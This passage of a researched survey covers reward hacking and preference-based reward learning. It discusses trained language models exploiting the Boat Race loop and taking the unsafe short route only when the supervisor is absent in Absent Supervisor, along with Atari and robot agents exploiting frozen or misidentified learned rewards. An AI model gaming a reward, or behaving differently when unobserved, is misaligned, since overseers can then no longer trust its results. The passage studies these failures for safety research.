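*EP-GRPO* (2026) reviews several remedies for groups with identical rewards. DAPO replaces these groups with fresh samples, while GRESO skips tasks that it predicts will produce them. RL-ZVP instead derives a signal from the model's uncertainty about each word or word fragment it produced. Fresh samples make better use of the policy's remaining variety, but almost none of them will contain a sequence that occurs once in 100 million attempts.

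### Boat Race with small networks and language models

Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, on Boat Race for a million steps each. They ran 20 random seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. Both algorithms earned high observed reward by moving back and forth instead of completing the race. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) reports that a small network trained with a third algorithm, PPO, also finds this exploit when it trains on the observed reward alone.

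Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the gridworlds into text. A language model reads the grid as characters and replies with a move. They trained the openly available model Qwen2.5 at four sizes (1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters), using GRPO with groups of four attempts. They also tested larger models without training them on the task. The table adds two calculated rows for perfect play over their 50-step runs.

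| Boat Race, 50 steps | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect laps (calculated) | 25 | 50 |
| Perfect stepping on and off one arrow (calculated) | 25 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B before training | −24.20 | −23.08 |
| Qwen2.5 14B before training | −35.24 | −28.68 |
| Qwen2.5 7B and 14B after training | about 22 | about 0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.07 | 48.42 |
| GPT-5-mini | 9.43 | 12.66 |
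| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.94 | −9.06 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, told to complete laps | 6.82 | 21.96 |

The trained models of all four sizes ended up moving back and forth over one arrow. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which was not trained on the task, completed laps. It earned about 48 points more hidden reward than the trained 7B and 14B models, but only about 2 points more observed reward.

In a 50-step run, the maximum observed reward is 25 × 3 − 50 = 25, because the agent can enter an arrow cell at most on every second step. The trained models were close to this limit. Çağatan and Zhao estimate the maximum at about 50, which would mean that the models earned less than half of what was available, but that figure applies to the 100-step runs of 2017. Leike and colleagues described the loophole as earning "the same amount of reward" as laps, and a comment in the code also describes the two as equal.

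This makes Çağatan and Zhao's explanation less convincing for Boat Race. They argue that the models failed to explore because a language model is competent enough from the start to go straight for the nearest reward, and it locks into that strategy before it ever samples a lap. The trained models may never have tried a full lap, but the reward would hardly have favoured it if they had. The agents of 2017 ended up in the same loop without a language model's initial competence, perhaps because the loop needs only two alternating moves, while a lap needs all four directions in the right order.

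Changing the reward itself would be a better repair. If the designers deducted 3 points whenever the agent stepped off an arrow the wrong way, the agent would lose a net 2 points per cycle of the loop but still earn 4 per lap.

Training also raised the hidden reward, from −23 and −29 to about 0, because the untrained models moved around the track so badly. The trained models' behaviour would not count as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, which uses the untrained models as the baseline, but it would if the baseline were a model that completes laps.

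The results for models not trained on the task are weaker evidence of reward hacking. Their prompts showed the grid and the possible moves but did not mention rewards. GPT-5-mini looped between two cells and noted in its reasoning that it was going back and forth, but it could not have been pursuing a reward it knew nothing about. Çağatan and Zhao call Qwen3-235B-Instruct's −9.06 a clear exploit, but its observed reward of −19.94 corresponds to entering only about ten arrow cells in 50 steps, whereas an agent that had mastered the exploit would have entered 25.

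### Absent Supervisor and Island Navigation after training

In Absent Supervisor, the hidden reward stayed near zero for the 1.5B and 3B models while the observed reward rose sharply. At 7B, two of three runs reached an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden reward of about 10, and the third stalled. The 14B model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25. The averages for three simple policies, again calculated from DeepMind's values, help put these figures in context.

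| Absent Supervisor | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the short route | 32 | 17 |
| Take the short route only when unsupervised | 44 | 29 |
| Always take the long route | 41 | 41 |
| Trained 7B model, two of three runs | about 25 | about 10 |
| Trained 14B model | about 40 | about 25 |

Çağatan and Zhao conclude that the models never discover the safe route and that the gap between the two rewards narrows at 14B. But with these rounded figures, the gap is 15 points at both sizes, as expected if the agent crosses the tile in every unsupervised run. The 14B model must also have found the long route and avoided the tile in some runs, because its hidden reward averages 25 and a run that crosses the tile earns at most 17.

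The 14B model most likely learned to take the long route when the supervisor was present and the short one otherwise, which is the best policy for the observed reward. It scored better than the 7B model on both measures because it had learned to avoid the penalty. Further optimisation would raise its hidden reward to 29 but no higher, since any further gain would reduce its observed reward.

In Island Navigation, the models failed for a different reason. The 1.5B, 3B and 7B models mistook the water for the goal, probably because entering either one ends the run. Entering the water quickly loses fewer points than wandering for 50 steps, so training reinforced the mistake. One 14B run escaped this failure by walking to the goal, which earned it close to the maximum reward of about 45. But the result did not hold across seeds, and Çağatan and Zhao are cautious about crediting it to model size.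 Still, this is the environment where a larger model could be expected to help, because reaching the goal earns far more reward than entering the water.

A correct reward does not always leave a model stuck in this way. In the Distributional Shift environment, the agent has to get past lava to a goal. The observed and hidden rewards are again the same, and training succeeded at all four sizes.

### Attempts to break the lock-in

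Çağatan and Zhao tried several changes to the training, none of which solved the problem.

They first tested whether the algorithm was assigning credit too coarsely, since GRPO gives a whole run one score. A variant called GiGPO also compares actions that different attempts took from the same position. It led to the same behaviour as GRPO in Absent Supervisor and Island Navigation, the two environments for which they report a comparison. In Absent Supervisor, one would expect this whichever routes the model had tried, because the short route earns more when there is no supervisor, and a more precise comparison would only make that clearer.

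The researchers then changed the prompt in Absent Supervisor to tell the model to value information, consider unvisited parts of the grid and ask whether the obvious move was really the best. The model explored more at first, but after finding the shortcut it settled on the same unsafe behaviour, only later than before. Showing it its last ten steps instead of the last two made no difference.

The last change was an *entropy bonus*, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability over more options. With a coefficient of 0.01, the models ended up with the same strategies as without it. With 0.1, they produced incoherent text and their rewards swung between large negative values. Çağatan and Zhao suggest that the bonus fails because it varies individual words, while the model needs to commit to a different route for many steps. Even if the probability of every correct step in the eight-step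 detour doubled, the model would complete the full sequence only about once in 390,000 attempts.

Çağatan and Zhao trained only one family of models, and the largest is much smaller than the leading models of 2026. They ran three seeds for the 7B model. Because of cost, they stopped the 14B runs on Absent Supervisor and Boat Race after more than 100 training steps, before the models had fully converged. The results are good evidence that common adjustments do not repair these particular rewards. They are weaker evidence on whether such adjustments would help where the intended behaviour earns clearly more reward than the exploit, because the models got stuck in only one such environment, Island Navigation.

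### Exploration methods for misleading rewards

Researchers call a reward *deceptive* if following it step by step leads away from its maximum. *Adaptive Combination of a Genetic Algorithm and Novelty Search for Deep Neuroevolution* (2022) gives the example of someone who wants to reach the 100th floor of a building. Climbing the stairs brings immediate progress, but the lift would get them there sooner, even after several minutes of waiting without progress. A *sparse* reward, by contrast, gives almost no feedback until the agent has completed a long sequence of correct actions.

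Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley studied deception with a simulated robot in a maze. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) describes how evolution that rewards closeness to the goal often leaves the robot in a dead end. Every way out first takes the robot further from the goal, so each small improvement in its behaviour lowers the reward.

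In 2008 Lehman and Stanley proposed *novelty search*, which ignores the reward while searching. The algorithm keeps an archive of earlier behaviours and scores each new one by how much it differs from them. It then selects the most unusual candidates, makes small random changes to them and repeats the process. Suppose the algorithm records how far along a corridor each robot stops, and the archive contains robots that stopped at 1, 2 and 3 metres. If the score is the distance to the nearest robot in the archive, a robot that stops at 2 metres scores 0 and one that stops at 9 metres scores 6, whether or not 9 metres is closer to the goal. Robots that stop at a dead end soon score nothing, because the archive is full of robots that ended there.

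The summary in *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) reports that novelty search found good solutions to two deceptive robotics tasks faster and more consistently than evolution guided by the reward. Someone still has to decide which differences in behaviour count as novel, and a poor choice would fill the archive with trivial variations. The method can also move on from a nearly very good solution without refining it, because a small improvement is not very novel.

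*Go-Explore* (2019) notes that the usual approach to sparse rewards had been to give the agent extra reward for exploring. *First return, then explore* (Stanley, Clune and colleagues, 2020) identifies two weaknesses in earlier exploration methods. An agent may forget how to reach a place it has visited (*detachment*), or it may start exploring before it has got back there (*derailment*). The Go-Explore algorithm, introduced in the 2019 paper, keeps an archive of places it has reached, picks a promising one, returns to it and only then explores.

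In the eight-step detour, an agent that can return to the last correct step needs only one more correct choice at a time. Each choice takes ten attempts on average, so the whole detour takes about 80 attempts instead of 100 million. In practice it would take more attempts, because the archive also fills up with places that lead nowhere. The agent also needs a reliable way to return, such as restoring a saved state of the simulator or training a policy to reach chosen places.

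Stanley, Clune and colleagues report that Go-Explore solved all the Atari games on which earlier algorithms had not outperformed humans. It improved on earlier scores by orders of magnitude on two especially hard games, Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall.

Exploration may also reduce reward at first, which discourages an agent that tries to do well on every run. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (2023) therefore separates exploring from exploiting. In one of its tests, a single exploratory run loses so much reward that the agent needs more than three exploiting runs to make up for it. Over ten runs, the method earned ten times as much total reward as the comparison methods. It learned to explore twice before exploiting and scored 2.0 points, against 1.78 for a hand-written strategy that explored once, as well as possible.

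All of these results show that better exploration can raise the reward, assuming the reward is correct. If an exploit earns more than the intended behaviour, the same methods will find the exploit more reliably. Novelty search ignores the reward while searching, but the user normally keeps the candidate with the highest score at the end. A wider search cannot lower that score, and may raise it by finding an exploit that a narrower search would have missed. In Absent Supervisor, an agent that knew only the long route would earn 41 points of hidden reward. If it discovered the shortcut and then optimised its observed reward, its hidden reward would fall to 29.

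The closest experimental evidence for this objection is Çağatan and Zhao's exploration prompt, which delayed the unsafe behaviour but did not prevent it. This was one prompt in one environment, and the model also found the shortcut without the prompt, so the experiment does not show that exploration uncovers exploits that would otherwise stay hidden. The objection also depends on selecting the winner by its proxy score. If people look through the archive before that selection, a wide search gives them a chance to notice an unforeseen high-scoring behaviour and change the reward.

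## How the agent's behaviour decides what people compare

An agent that has settled on one way of earning reward produces much the same trajectory every time. If the designers are learning the reward from people's comparisons of clips, the clips come from those trajectories, so people rank slightly different versions of one behaviour. Even if they rank every pair correctly, the reward model can still be badly wrong about other behaviours.

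### The loss depends only on clips that people saw

The loss that Christiano and colleagues minimise adds up the disagreement between the reward model and people's answers over every comparison in the database. Dividing it by the number of comparisons gives an average. With many randomly chosen pairs, this average approaches

average loss = Σ q(A) q(B) × loss(A, B),

where the sum runs over all possible pairs of clips and q(A) is the share of clip A among the clips that the agent produces. A clip that the agent never produces has q = 0 and drops out of the sum, so the reward model can give it any value without changing the loss.

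In the real system, comparisons accumulate during training, so q is a mixture of everything the agent has done so far. Christiano and colleagues also favour pairs for which several reward models give different predictions, instead of choosing at random. But they take the candidates from the agent's latest clips, so this only changes how much weight each clip gets and adds no behaviour that the agent has not shown.

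A neural network outputs a reward even for behaviour that nobody has judged. That reward depends on the network's starting weights, its structure and any trends it learned from the clips that people judged.

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) illustrate the problem in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* with a train driver who can stay on the current track or switch to another. One possible reward counts how many people are harmed. Another forbids diverting the train towards anyone, even to save more people. Suppose that in every training situation, either one of the tracks is empty or fewer people stand on the current track than on the other. The two rewards then always favour the same choice, so judgements about these situations could not show which reward people hold, however many were collected. Telling the rewards apart would require a situation with some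 people on the other track and more on the current one.

### Apples judged from one side

In the orchard example, each of the first five apples is worth 1 point to the household and each further apple costs it 2. Suppose the designers don't know this and fit the simplest possible reward model to people's comparisons:

r(n) = wn

Here n is the number of apples taken and w is the only weight. The people who compare the clips know exactly what the apples are worth, and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.

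If the agent takes too many apples, its clips might show 8, 9 or 10, with true values of −1, −3 and −5. A person who compares 8 with 10 prefers 8 with probability

1 / [1 + exp(−4)] = 0.98.

The reward model's prediction for the same pair is 1 / [1 + exp(2w)], which equals 0.98 when w = −2. This weight also fits the other comparisons exactly. The model therefore always gives a higher reward for taking fewer apples, so the next agent takes none.

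A weak agent whose clips show 0, 1 or 2 apples has the opposite effect. People prefer 2 apples to 0 with probability 1 / [1 + exp(−2)] = 0.88, which gives w = 1. The reward model therefore always scores more apples higher, so the next agent takes all ten.

Finally, suppose every clip shows ten apples. Both clips in a pair then get the same reward whatever w is, so the predicted probability is always 0.5, the loss is always ln 2 ≈ 0.69, and the comparisons do not change w.

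| Apples in the clips | Example of people's preference | Learned w | Next agent takes | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 9 or 10 | 8 over 10: 0.98 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 2 | 2 over 0: 0.88 | 1 | 10 | −5 |
| Always 10 | 10 over 10: 0.5 | Unchanged | 0 or 10, depending on the initial w | 0 or −5 |

In the first two cases, the reward model predicts people's answers perfectly. It would also pass a test on comparisons the designers had set aside, because the clips in those comparisons come from the same agent. But it doesn't lead the next agent to take five in either case.

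The ties in the third case are useless because the clips are identical, but a tie between different clips trains the reward model to give them equal rewards. In Atari games where points are rare, two clips often both score zero, and Christiano and colleagues note that such ties help the reward model as long as they are not too common.

Repeating the process would not necessarily help. If the designers discard old comparisons, the agent that takes no apples might occasionally try one or two. People would prefer the clips with more apples, w would become 1, and the next agent would take ten. Its clips might show 8, 9 or 10 apples again, and the agents would keep alternating between too few and too many. If the designers instead keep equal numbers of both kinds of comparison, w ≈ −0.17 and the agent still takes none.

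The problem is partly that a straight line cannot peak at five. A more flexible model could store a separate reward for each number of apples, all starting at zero. After comparisons of 8, 9 and 10, it would give them rewards of 2, 0 and −2, while the rewards for 0 to 7 would still be zero. The next agent would take eight apples, which is better than ten but still worth −1 to the household. The comparisons would have taught the model nothing about five apples, the number people want.

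Poor coverage is less damaging when the reward model has the right form. For a true reward that is linear in the model's features, Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, derive a bound in which the number of comparisons needed is proportional to how much the behaviour to be scored varies, divided by how much the compared clips differed. Suppose the household did value every apple equally, and the designers wanted to score agents that take anything from 0 to 10. The squared difference between two random clips averages 20 if the clips show every number from 0 to 10 equally often, but only 1.33 if they show 8, 9 or 10 equally often. By this bound, the narrow clips would require 15 times as many comparisons. If every clip showed ten apples, no number of comparisons would be enough. In the original orchard, where the value peaks at five, more comparisons of 8, 9 and 10 would only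 make the designers more confident in the wrong slope.

### Why overrated behaviour is easier to correct

Sampling clips from the agent can correct the reward model's mistakes. If the model overrates a behaviour, training makes the agent do it more often. More clips then show it, people prefer the alternatives, and its reward falls. If the model underrates a behaviour, the agent avoids it and people may never see it again, so its reward stays too low.

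To correct a behaviour's reward relative to the alternatives, people have to compare it with something else. If a share p of all clips shows the behaviour and the system pairs clips at random, the chance that exactly one clip in a pair shows it is 2p(1 − p). For 700 comparisons, the number used in some of the 2017 robot experiments, this gives:

| Share of clips that show the behaviour | Comparisons with something else, out of 700 |
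|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.14 |
| 1% | 14 |
| 10% | 126 |
| 50% | 350 |
| 99% | 14 |
| 100% | 0 |

An overrated behaviour that starts out rare becomes more common as the agent learns to do it, so for a while people often compare it with alternatives. An underrated behaviour becomes rarer, so people have fewer chances to correct the mistake.

The table also shows when new comparisons fail to correct an overrated behaviour. If the agent changes so quickly that nearly every new clip shows the exploit, people have little to compare it with. This happens when the reward model learns from a weak agent's clips that more apples are better, and the next agent always takes ten. The reward for ten apples is far too high, but every new comparison is a tie. Correction also fails if people have stopped answering questions, or if a two-second clip does not show what is wrong.

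Bakshi and Bose tested the same kind of correction using a program in place of people. A simulated robot arm had to open a drawer. At each step, a planner tried many sequences of actions in the simulator and favoured those that scored well on a reward learned from comparisons. When that reward was learned from 500 comparisons of clips from an imitation-trained policy and noisy variants of it, the planner opened the drawer in only 11 of 20 runs. In one recorded run, it moved the arm to a part of the workspace that the clips had never shown, where the learned reward was high.

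Bakshi and Bose then kept the total at 500 comparisons but took half of them from runs the planner had made with a reward model trained on the first 250. The average true return rose from 504 to 834, and the arm opened the drawer in 8 of 10 runs. Judging the planner's behaviour evidently corrected some of the overrating, but the imitation-trained policy on its own still did better, with a return of 898 and 10 successes in 10 runs. These were small samples from one task, and the experiment did not separately measure whether underrated behaviour stayed underrated.

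An agent that keeps exploring can also recover behaviour that the reward model underrates. The flexible apple model led the agent to take eight apples. If the agent sometimes takes seven or nine, people will prefer seven to eight with probability 0.88. The reward for seven then rises above the reward for eight, and the agent moves to seven, then six, then five. It stops at five because people prefer five to both four and six. This works only because each small step is an improvement. If the better behaviour required the eight-step detour described earlier, small variations would almost never produce a clip of it.

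Christiano and colleagues adjusted the entropy bonus of the algorithm they used for the simulated robots, because it can explore too little when the reward keeps changing. Reddy and colleagues instead generate some behaviour with low predicted reward for people to judge, since an agent that maximises reward would seldom show it.

Older comparisons help too, because they preserve people's judgements of behaviour that the agent has since abandoned. But they mostly show a less skilled agent. An early clip of a robot falling over shows that falling is bad, but not how the robot should run. If the agent only tried a good strategy clumsily before giving it up, the old clips show the clumsy version.

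Keeping old comparisons also does not guarantee that people compare old behaviour with new. Suppose one batch compares 0, 1 and 2 apples with one another and a later batch compares 8, 9 and 10. The flexible apple model could add 100 to all three rewards in the later batch without changing its predictions, so the data would not determine whether 2 apples are better than 8. People would have to compare 2 with 8 directly or link them through a chain of other comparisons. Christiano and colleagues keep all past answers but choose new pairs from the agent's latest behaviour, so they rely partly on the neural network to put early and late behaviour on the same scale.

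### A Pong agent that would not lose or score

Christiano and colleagues tested collecting all the comparisons at the beginning of training. In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the opponent misses it. The agent trained on these early comparisons sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies.

An agent that is just learning Pong misses the ball often and rarely scores. Clips of its play often show it losing a point or keeping the ball in play, but seldom winning a point. A reward model trained on these clips could correctly learn that a rally is better than a miss without learning that a winning shot is better than a rally. The agent eventually mastered rallies and showed behaviour that was missing from the early clips, but by then people had stopped comparing its clips.

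The answers in this experiment came from a program that knew the game's score, so human error cannot explain the result. But Christiano and colleagues say only that it happened "sometimes" and do not examine the early clips. They conclude that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns. Even when feedback continues, its timing can matter. They attribute the agent's irregular progress with the simulated Hopper robot to one contractor who departed from the usual labelling schedule.

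### Learned rewards that fail a fresh agent

Most experiments with learned rewards measure the performance of the agent that trained alongside the reward model. That agent may do well even if the final reward model could not train a new agent to do the task. The original agent learned from a series of reward models, each of which only had to give useful guidance on the agent's behaviour at the time.

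McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, therefore add a second stage. They call the agent that supplies the clips the *sampler*. Once the reward model is finished, they freeze it and use it to train a new agent, the *relearner*, from scratch. A *relearning failure* occurs when the relearner performs poorly on the true reward although the sampler performed well.

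A relearning failure may not matter to someone who only wants a policy for one fixed task, since they can keep the sampler and discard the reward model. It matters if they want to reuse the reward with a better algorithm or a different kind of agent. McKinney and colleagues argue that a method whose reward fails in relearning has learned a policy and not really a reward.

McKinney and colleagues ran their main experiment on HalfCheetah, the simulated runner. A program compared pairs of 50-step clips, choosing between them with the Bradley–Terry probabilities given by the true reward. Each reward model received 2,000 comparisons, spread evenly over 50 rounds, and the sampler kept training between rounds. They varied the total length of this training from 1 million to 8 million steps but kept the number of comparisons fixed. For each length, they trained ten reward models and used each one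 to train five relearners.

Longer training produced better samplers but worse relearners. Both used the same algorithm and settings, so a change of algorithm cannot explain the difference.

The comparison data from two example runs suggests why. Most clips from the run with 8 million steps had a high true reward, while those from the run with 1 million were spread more evenly from low to high. McKinney and colleagues propose that a reward model trained mostly on clips of good running fits the differences between them too closely and gives poor guidance on everything else. A relearner needs that other guidance because it begins with random movements.

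Each round had about 40 comparisons, and the sampler trained for 20,000 steps per round in the shortest setting and 160,000 in the longest. Suppose it needs 800,000 steps to learn to run. In the shortest setting, this takes 40 rounds, so about 1,600 of the 2,000 comparisons show the sampler while it is still learning. In the longest, it takes five rounds, so only about 200 do. People would make the same number of comparisons in both settings, but would see far less of the change from flailing to running in the longest.

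This explanation is still a hypothesis. McKinney and colleagues did not test it directly, for example by adding clips of poor running to the data from the longest runs and training new relearners on the result. They also note that HalfCheetah's true reward is very simple, essentially a linear function of the robot's speed and effort, and that relearning may fail for other reasons in more complex tasks.

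The effect did not appear in a much smaller environment, a 10 × 10 grid in which the agent starts in one corner and earns 10 points for reaching another. With longer training, the sampler and relearner both improved and then levelled off, and the relearner did slightly better than the sampler. Beyond 400,000 training steps, the learned reward moved further from the true reward as measured by EPIC, a distance between reward functions that ignores differences, such as scale, that do not affect which policy is best. This did not noticeably harm the relearner.

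McKinney and colleagues suggest that a partial failure is unlikely on such a small grid. Either the sampler finds the best policy for the learned reward in every round, in which case a relearner will match it, or it explores too little and the whole process fails. The method of producing relearners may also matter. On the grid, they calculated a near-optimal policy for the learned reward directly, whereas the HalfCheetah relearner had to learn by trial and error. Calculating a policy directly doesn't require a reward model that can guide an untrained agent.

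### When the unseen half of a grid looks attractive

Relearning failed in a different way in a second grid world. A wall with a narrow gap divided its 20 × 20 cells into an inside and an outside half, and the agent earned reward for staying inside. The agents that supplied the clips usually stayed there, so few clips showed the outside. McKinney and colleagues describe the learned reward in such places as "largely unconstrained by the data".

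When the reward model was a single neural network, it could give very high rewards to outside cells for no good reason. If one of these rewards was higher than every reward inside, the best policy under the learned reward was to go to that cell. The relearners' results therefore varied widely. Some did much better than their samplers, and almost as many did much worse, with true returns near zero.

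McKinney and colleagues then used an *ensemble* of five networks. They trained each network on a different random sample of the comparisons, scaled its output and used the average as the reward. Every relearner now did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers performed about as well as before, so testing only them would not have shown the improvement.

Averaging helps because five networks are unlikely to make the same large mistake about a cell. Suppose the inside is worth 10 and each network gives each of 200 unseen cells a random reward with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. A single network then has about a 99 per cent chance of rating at least one unseen cell above 10. If the five networks' errors are independent, the standard deviation of their average is 5/√5 = 2.24, and the chance falls to less than 0.1 per cent.

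Real networks are less independent than this because they learn from overlapping data and can learn the same mistaken trend. For example, five straight-line models trained on clips of 8, 9 and 10 apples would all predict the highest reward for zero apples. Averaging removes random errors about the outside half but adds no new judgements about that half. McKinney and colleagues report this benefit only for the grid world, not for HalfCheetah, where the reward model was a single network.

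### A game agent with unbalanced starting points

Clips can be unbalanced in ways unrelated to how good the behaviour is. In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained an agent in the video game Bleeding Edge, where players start at one of four points on an island and leave by one of three jump pads. They wanted the agent to use only the pad they chose. The agent first learned to imitate human players, and they then trained it further on 300 successful runs, 100 for each pad.

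A program compared the agent's runs. It ranked runs that reached the chosen pad highest, then runs that reached another pad, then runs that reached none. Within each group, it ranked shorter runs higher. Jelley and colleagues trained two kinds of reward model on these comparisons. One received the game images as encoded by the imitation-trained agent's own network. The other received the images after a random transformation that had not been trained on the game.

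When the chosen pad was on the right, the second kind of model became less accurate as it received more comparisons. Its accuracy on new pairs fell to about 20 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Jelley and colleagues found that 84 per cent of the runs that reached the right-hand pad had begun at the bottom-left starting point, and only 1 per cent at the two points on the right. They suggest that the model may have learned to prefer short runs that began at the bottom left, instead of runs that ended at the correct pad.

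This kind of mistake is easy to make with these data, because the starting point almost always predicts the outcome. But it probably does not fully explain why accuracy was so far below chance. The test runs came from the same agent and presumably had the same imbalance. In a pair where only one run reached the right-hand pad, that run would usually be the one from the bottom left, so a preference for this starting point should often have given the correct answer. The results for this kind of model also varied widely between training runs.

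The model that used the agent's own network learned from the same unbalanced clips, yet it reached about 90 per cent accuracy with 100 comparisons and was close to perfect with 500,000. The imbalance therefore did not make a bad reward inevitable. A suitable representation of the images helped the model tell the destination from the starting point.

Even with an accurate reward model, the agent learned to use the right-hand pad more slowly than the left. After a day of reinforcement learning it succeeded only about 40 per cent of the time. It began half its runs on the right-hand side and almost never reached the right-hand pad from there, so training had hardly any successes to reinforce. An earlier version of the agent, before the extra training on 300 runs, had more varied behaviour and learned the two sides more evenly, although it learned more slowly and succeeded less often in the end.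 The extra training had made the agent more competent but had removed some of the variety that both the reward model and the agent needed.

### First comparisons from an agent with an arbitrary reward

In some systems, an agent trained on a proxy reward supplies the first clips for comparison. In *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control*, Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic (2026) trained an agent to control the traffic lights at a simulated junction, starting with "an arbitrary proxy reward". They then fitted the initial reward model to comparisons of the agent's behaviour. A small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, made these comparisons instead of people. It read a description of two stretches of traffic and the designers' priorities, then chose the better stretch.

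If the proxy rewarded only east–west traffic, the first clips might all show long queues to the north and south. The comparisons would then provide little evidence about how much a shorter queue in those directions is worth. The proxy's influence should fade as training continues, because Zhao and colleagues keep drawing new pairs from a growing store of the agent's behaviour. The store can contain both old and new clips, so the language model can compare early and late behaviour directly.

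The final agent did better than agents trained only to let many vehicles through or only to reduce emissions. It came close to an agent trained on a weighted sum of the two goals, for which the researchers had tried nine weights. It emitted about 65 grams of carbon dioxide per second, compared with 60 for the weighted-sum agent. The first comparisons therefore did not prevent a good result here.

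Zhao and colleagues discarded the 44 per cent of pairs in which the language model did not favour either option, which is nearly 9,000 of the roughly 20,000 comparisons in each run. This removes some unreliable answers, but it may also change which behaviour the reward model learns about, because close decisions are more likely to be discarded than easy ones.

Bakshi and Bose found that undecided pairs can matter. One of them compared 300 pairs of clips of the robot arm and could not decide about 55. When they removed those 55 pairs and ordered the rest by true return, the planner never opened the drawer. When they removed 55 pairs at random, it succeeded in 6 of 10 runs. The close pairs evidently contained information about fine differences that the clear pairs lacked. The undecided traffic pairs may be different, since some could reflect the limits of a small language model rather than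 real similarity between the clips.

Zhao and colleagues did not test whether the choice of proxy affects the result. They could test this by starting several runs with different proxies, such as one favouring each direction of traffic, and giving every run the same number of comparisons. If the final agents still differed in how they treated the two directions, the behaviour of each run's first agent would have had a lasting influence on the learned reward.

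## What happens when a learned reward is optimised hard

Designers usually test a reward model on comparisons held back from its training. The result is an average over the behaviour in those comparisons, so rare errors hardly affect it. These errors matter much more once reinforcement learning steers an agent towards the behaviour that the model overrates.

The simplest optimiser for a language model is *best-of-n sampling*. The model writes n answers to a prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest score from the reward model. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 is bad but scores higher than any ordinary answer. Only about 0.2 per cent of random test pairs contain such an answer, so a test could still show an accuracy of 99.8 per cent. The chance that the system picks a bad answer of this kind is 1 − 0.999ⁿ:

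| Answers sampled (n) | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of picking a misjudged answer | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |

Reinforcement learning can reach the same result with fewer samples per prompt, because training makes each overrated answer it finds more likely in the next batch. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes how the reward usually keeps climbing while separate evaluations peak and then decline. The model can exploit the reward by writing wordy, confident-sounding answers that are no more helpful, or by repeating rare tokens (words or word fragments) that the reward model happens to score highly.

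### Freezing a learned Atari reward

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues tested what happens when people stop correcting a reward model in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). Their agents first imitated recordings of an expert player, then trained on a reward model learned from comparisons of 25-step clips. In most experiments, a program that knew the game's score made the comparisons, up to 6,800 per run. New comparisons arrived throughout the 50 million steps of training.

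For each of nine games, they then froze the reward model from the most successful run and used it to train a new agent from scratch. Although this agent had a well-trained reward from the start, it did not do significantly better in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three, the predicted reward rose sharply while the true score collapsed.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes two of the failures. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent had to use a ladder to reach a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. In Private Eye, it walked left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, sometimes jumping towards the suspect and missing.

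Ibarz and colleagues added these three games to their tests because exploration is hard in them. Points are rare in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, so many pairs of clips were ties. Comparisons also contain little information about the size of a reward, since comparing a 100-point clip with a 10-point clip gives the same answer as comparing an 11-point clip with a 10-point clip.

Ibarz and colleagues found that the learned rewards matched the true ones less closely over 25 steps than over 1,000, and they connect the loopholes to this imprecise timing. A reward model that gives reward half a second before the agent scores will still predict most comparisons correctly, because most clips that show the approach also show the score. But an agent may be able to collect that reward repeatedly by making the approach without scoring.

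Loopholes did not last while comparisons continued, because new clips showed each exploit once it became common. Ibarz and colleagues saw some temporary drops in performance during this training, especially when the labels contained errors, but found persistent reward hacking only with frozen rewards. McKinney and colleagues later called this kind of failure relearning failure. Human mistakes cannot explain the frozen-reward failures, because a program supplied the labels. But each game's result depends on a single frozen reward model, so the experiment gives little idea of how often freezing would fail.

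### Accurate reward models that reward the wrong feature

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studies how a reward model can pass its test and still produce a bad agent. The three simulated tasks were a two-jointed arm reaching for a target (Reacher), a robot feeding a person with a spoon, and a robot scratching an itch on a person's arm. The training clips came from an expert policy whose share of random actions varied from 0 to 100%, so they showed both good and bad behaviour. Each reward model learned from 52,326 comparisons between clips, labelled using the true reward.

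The table compares an agent trained on the learned reward with an agent trained on the true reward.

| Task | Accuracy on test comparisons | Learned reward earned by the two agents | Success rate of the two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 and 3.4 | 10% and 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 and 124.0 | 60% and 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 and 10.3 | 1% and 97% |

In every task, the worse agent earned more learned reward. The reinforcement learning algorithm had therefore succeeded in optimising the learned reward, and the fault was in the reward itself.

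The Reacher arm folded up and spun very fast. In the training data, speed had a slight positive correlation with the true reward, so the reward model assigned slightly higher rewards to faster movement. The correlation was too weak to cause many errors on the test, but the spinning arm moved much faster than the arm did in most of the clips, so the model gave it a large reward.

The feeding robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. Nearly all the runs in the data approached the mouth from the front. Let y be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth in centimetres, with negative values behind it, and suppose that the true reward is −|y| while the learned reward is −y. The two rewards are equal in front of the mouth, but 20 cm behind it the true reward is −20 and the learned reward is +20. Test clips that also approach from the front cannot reveal this difference.

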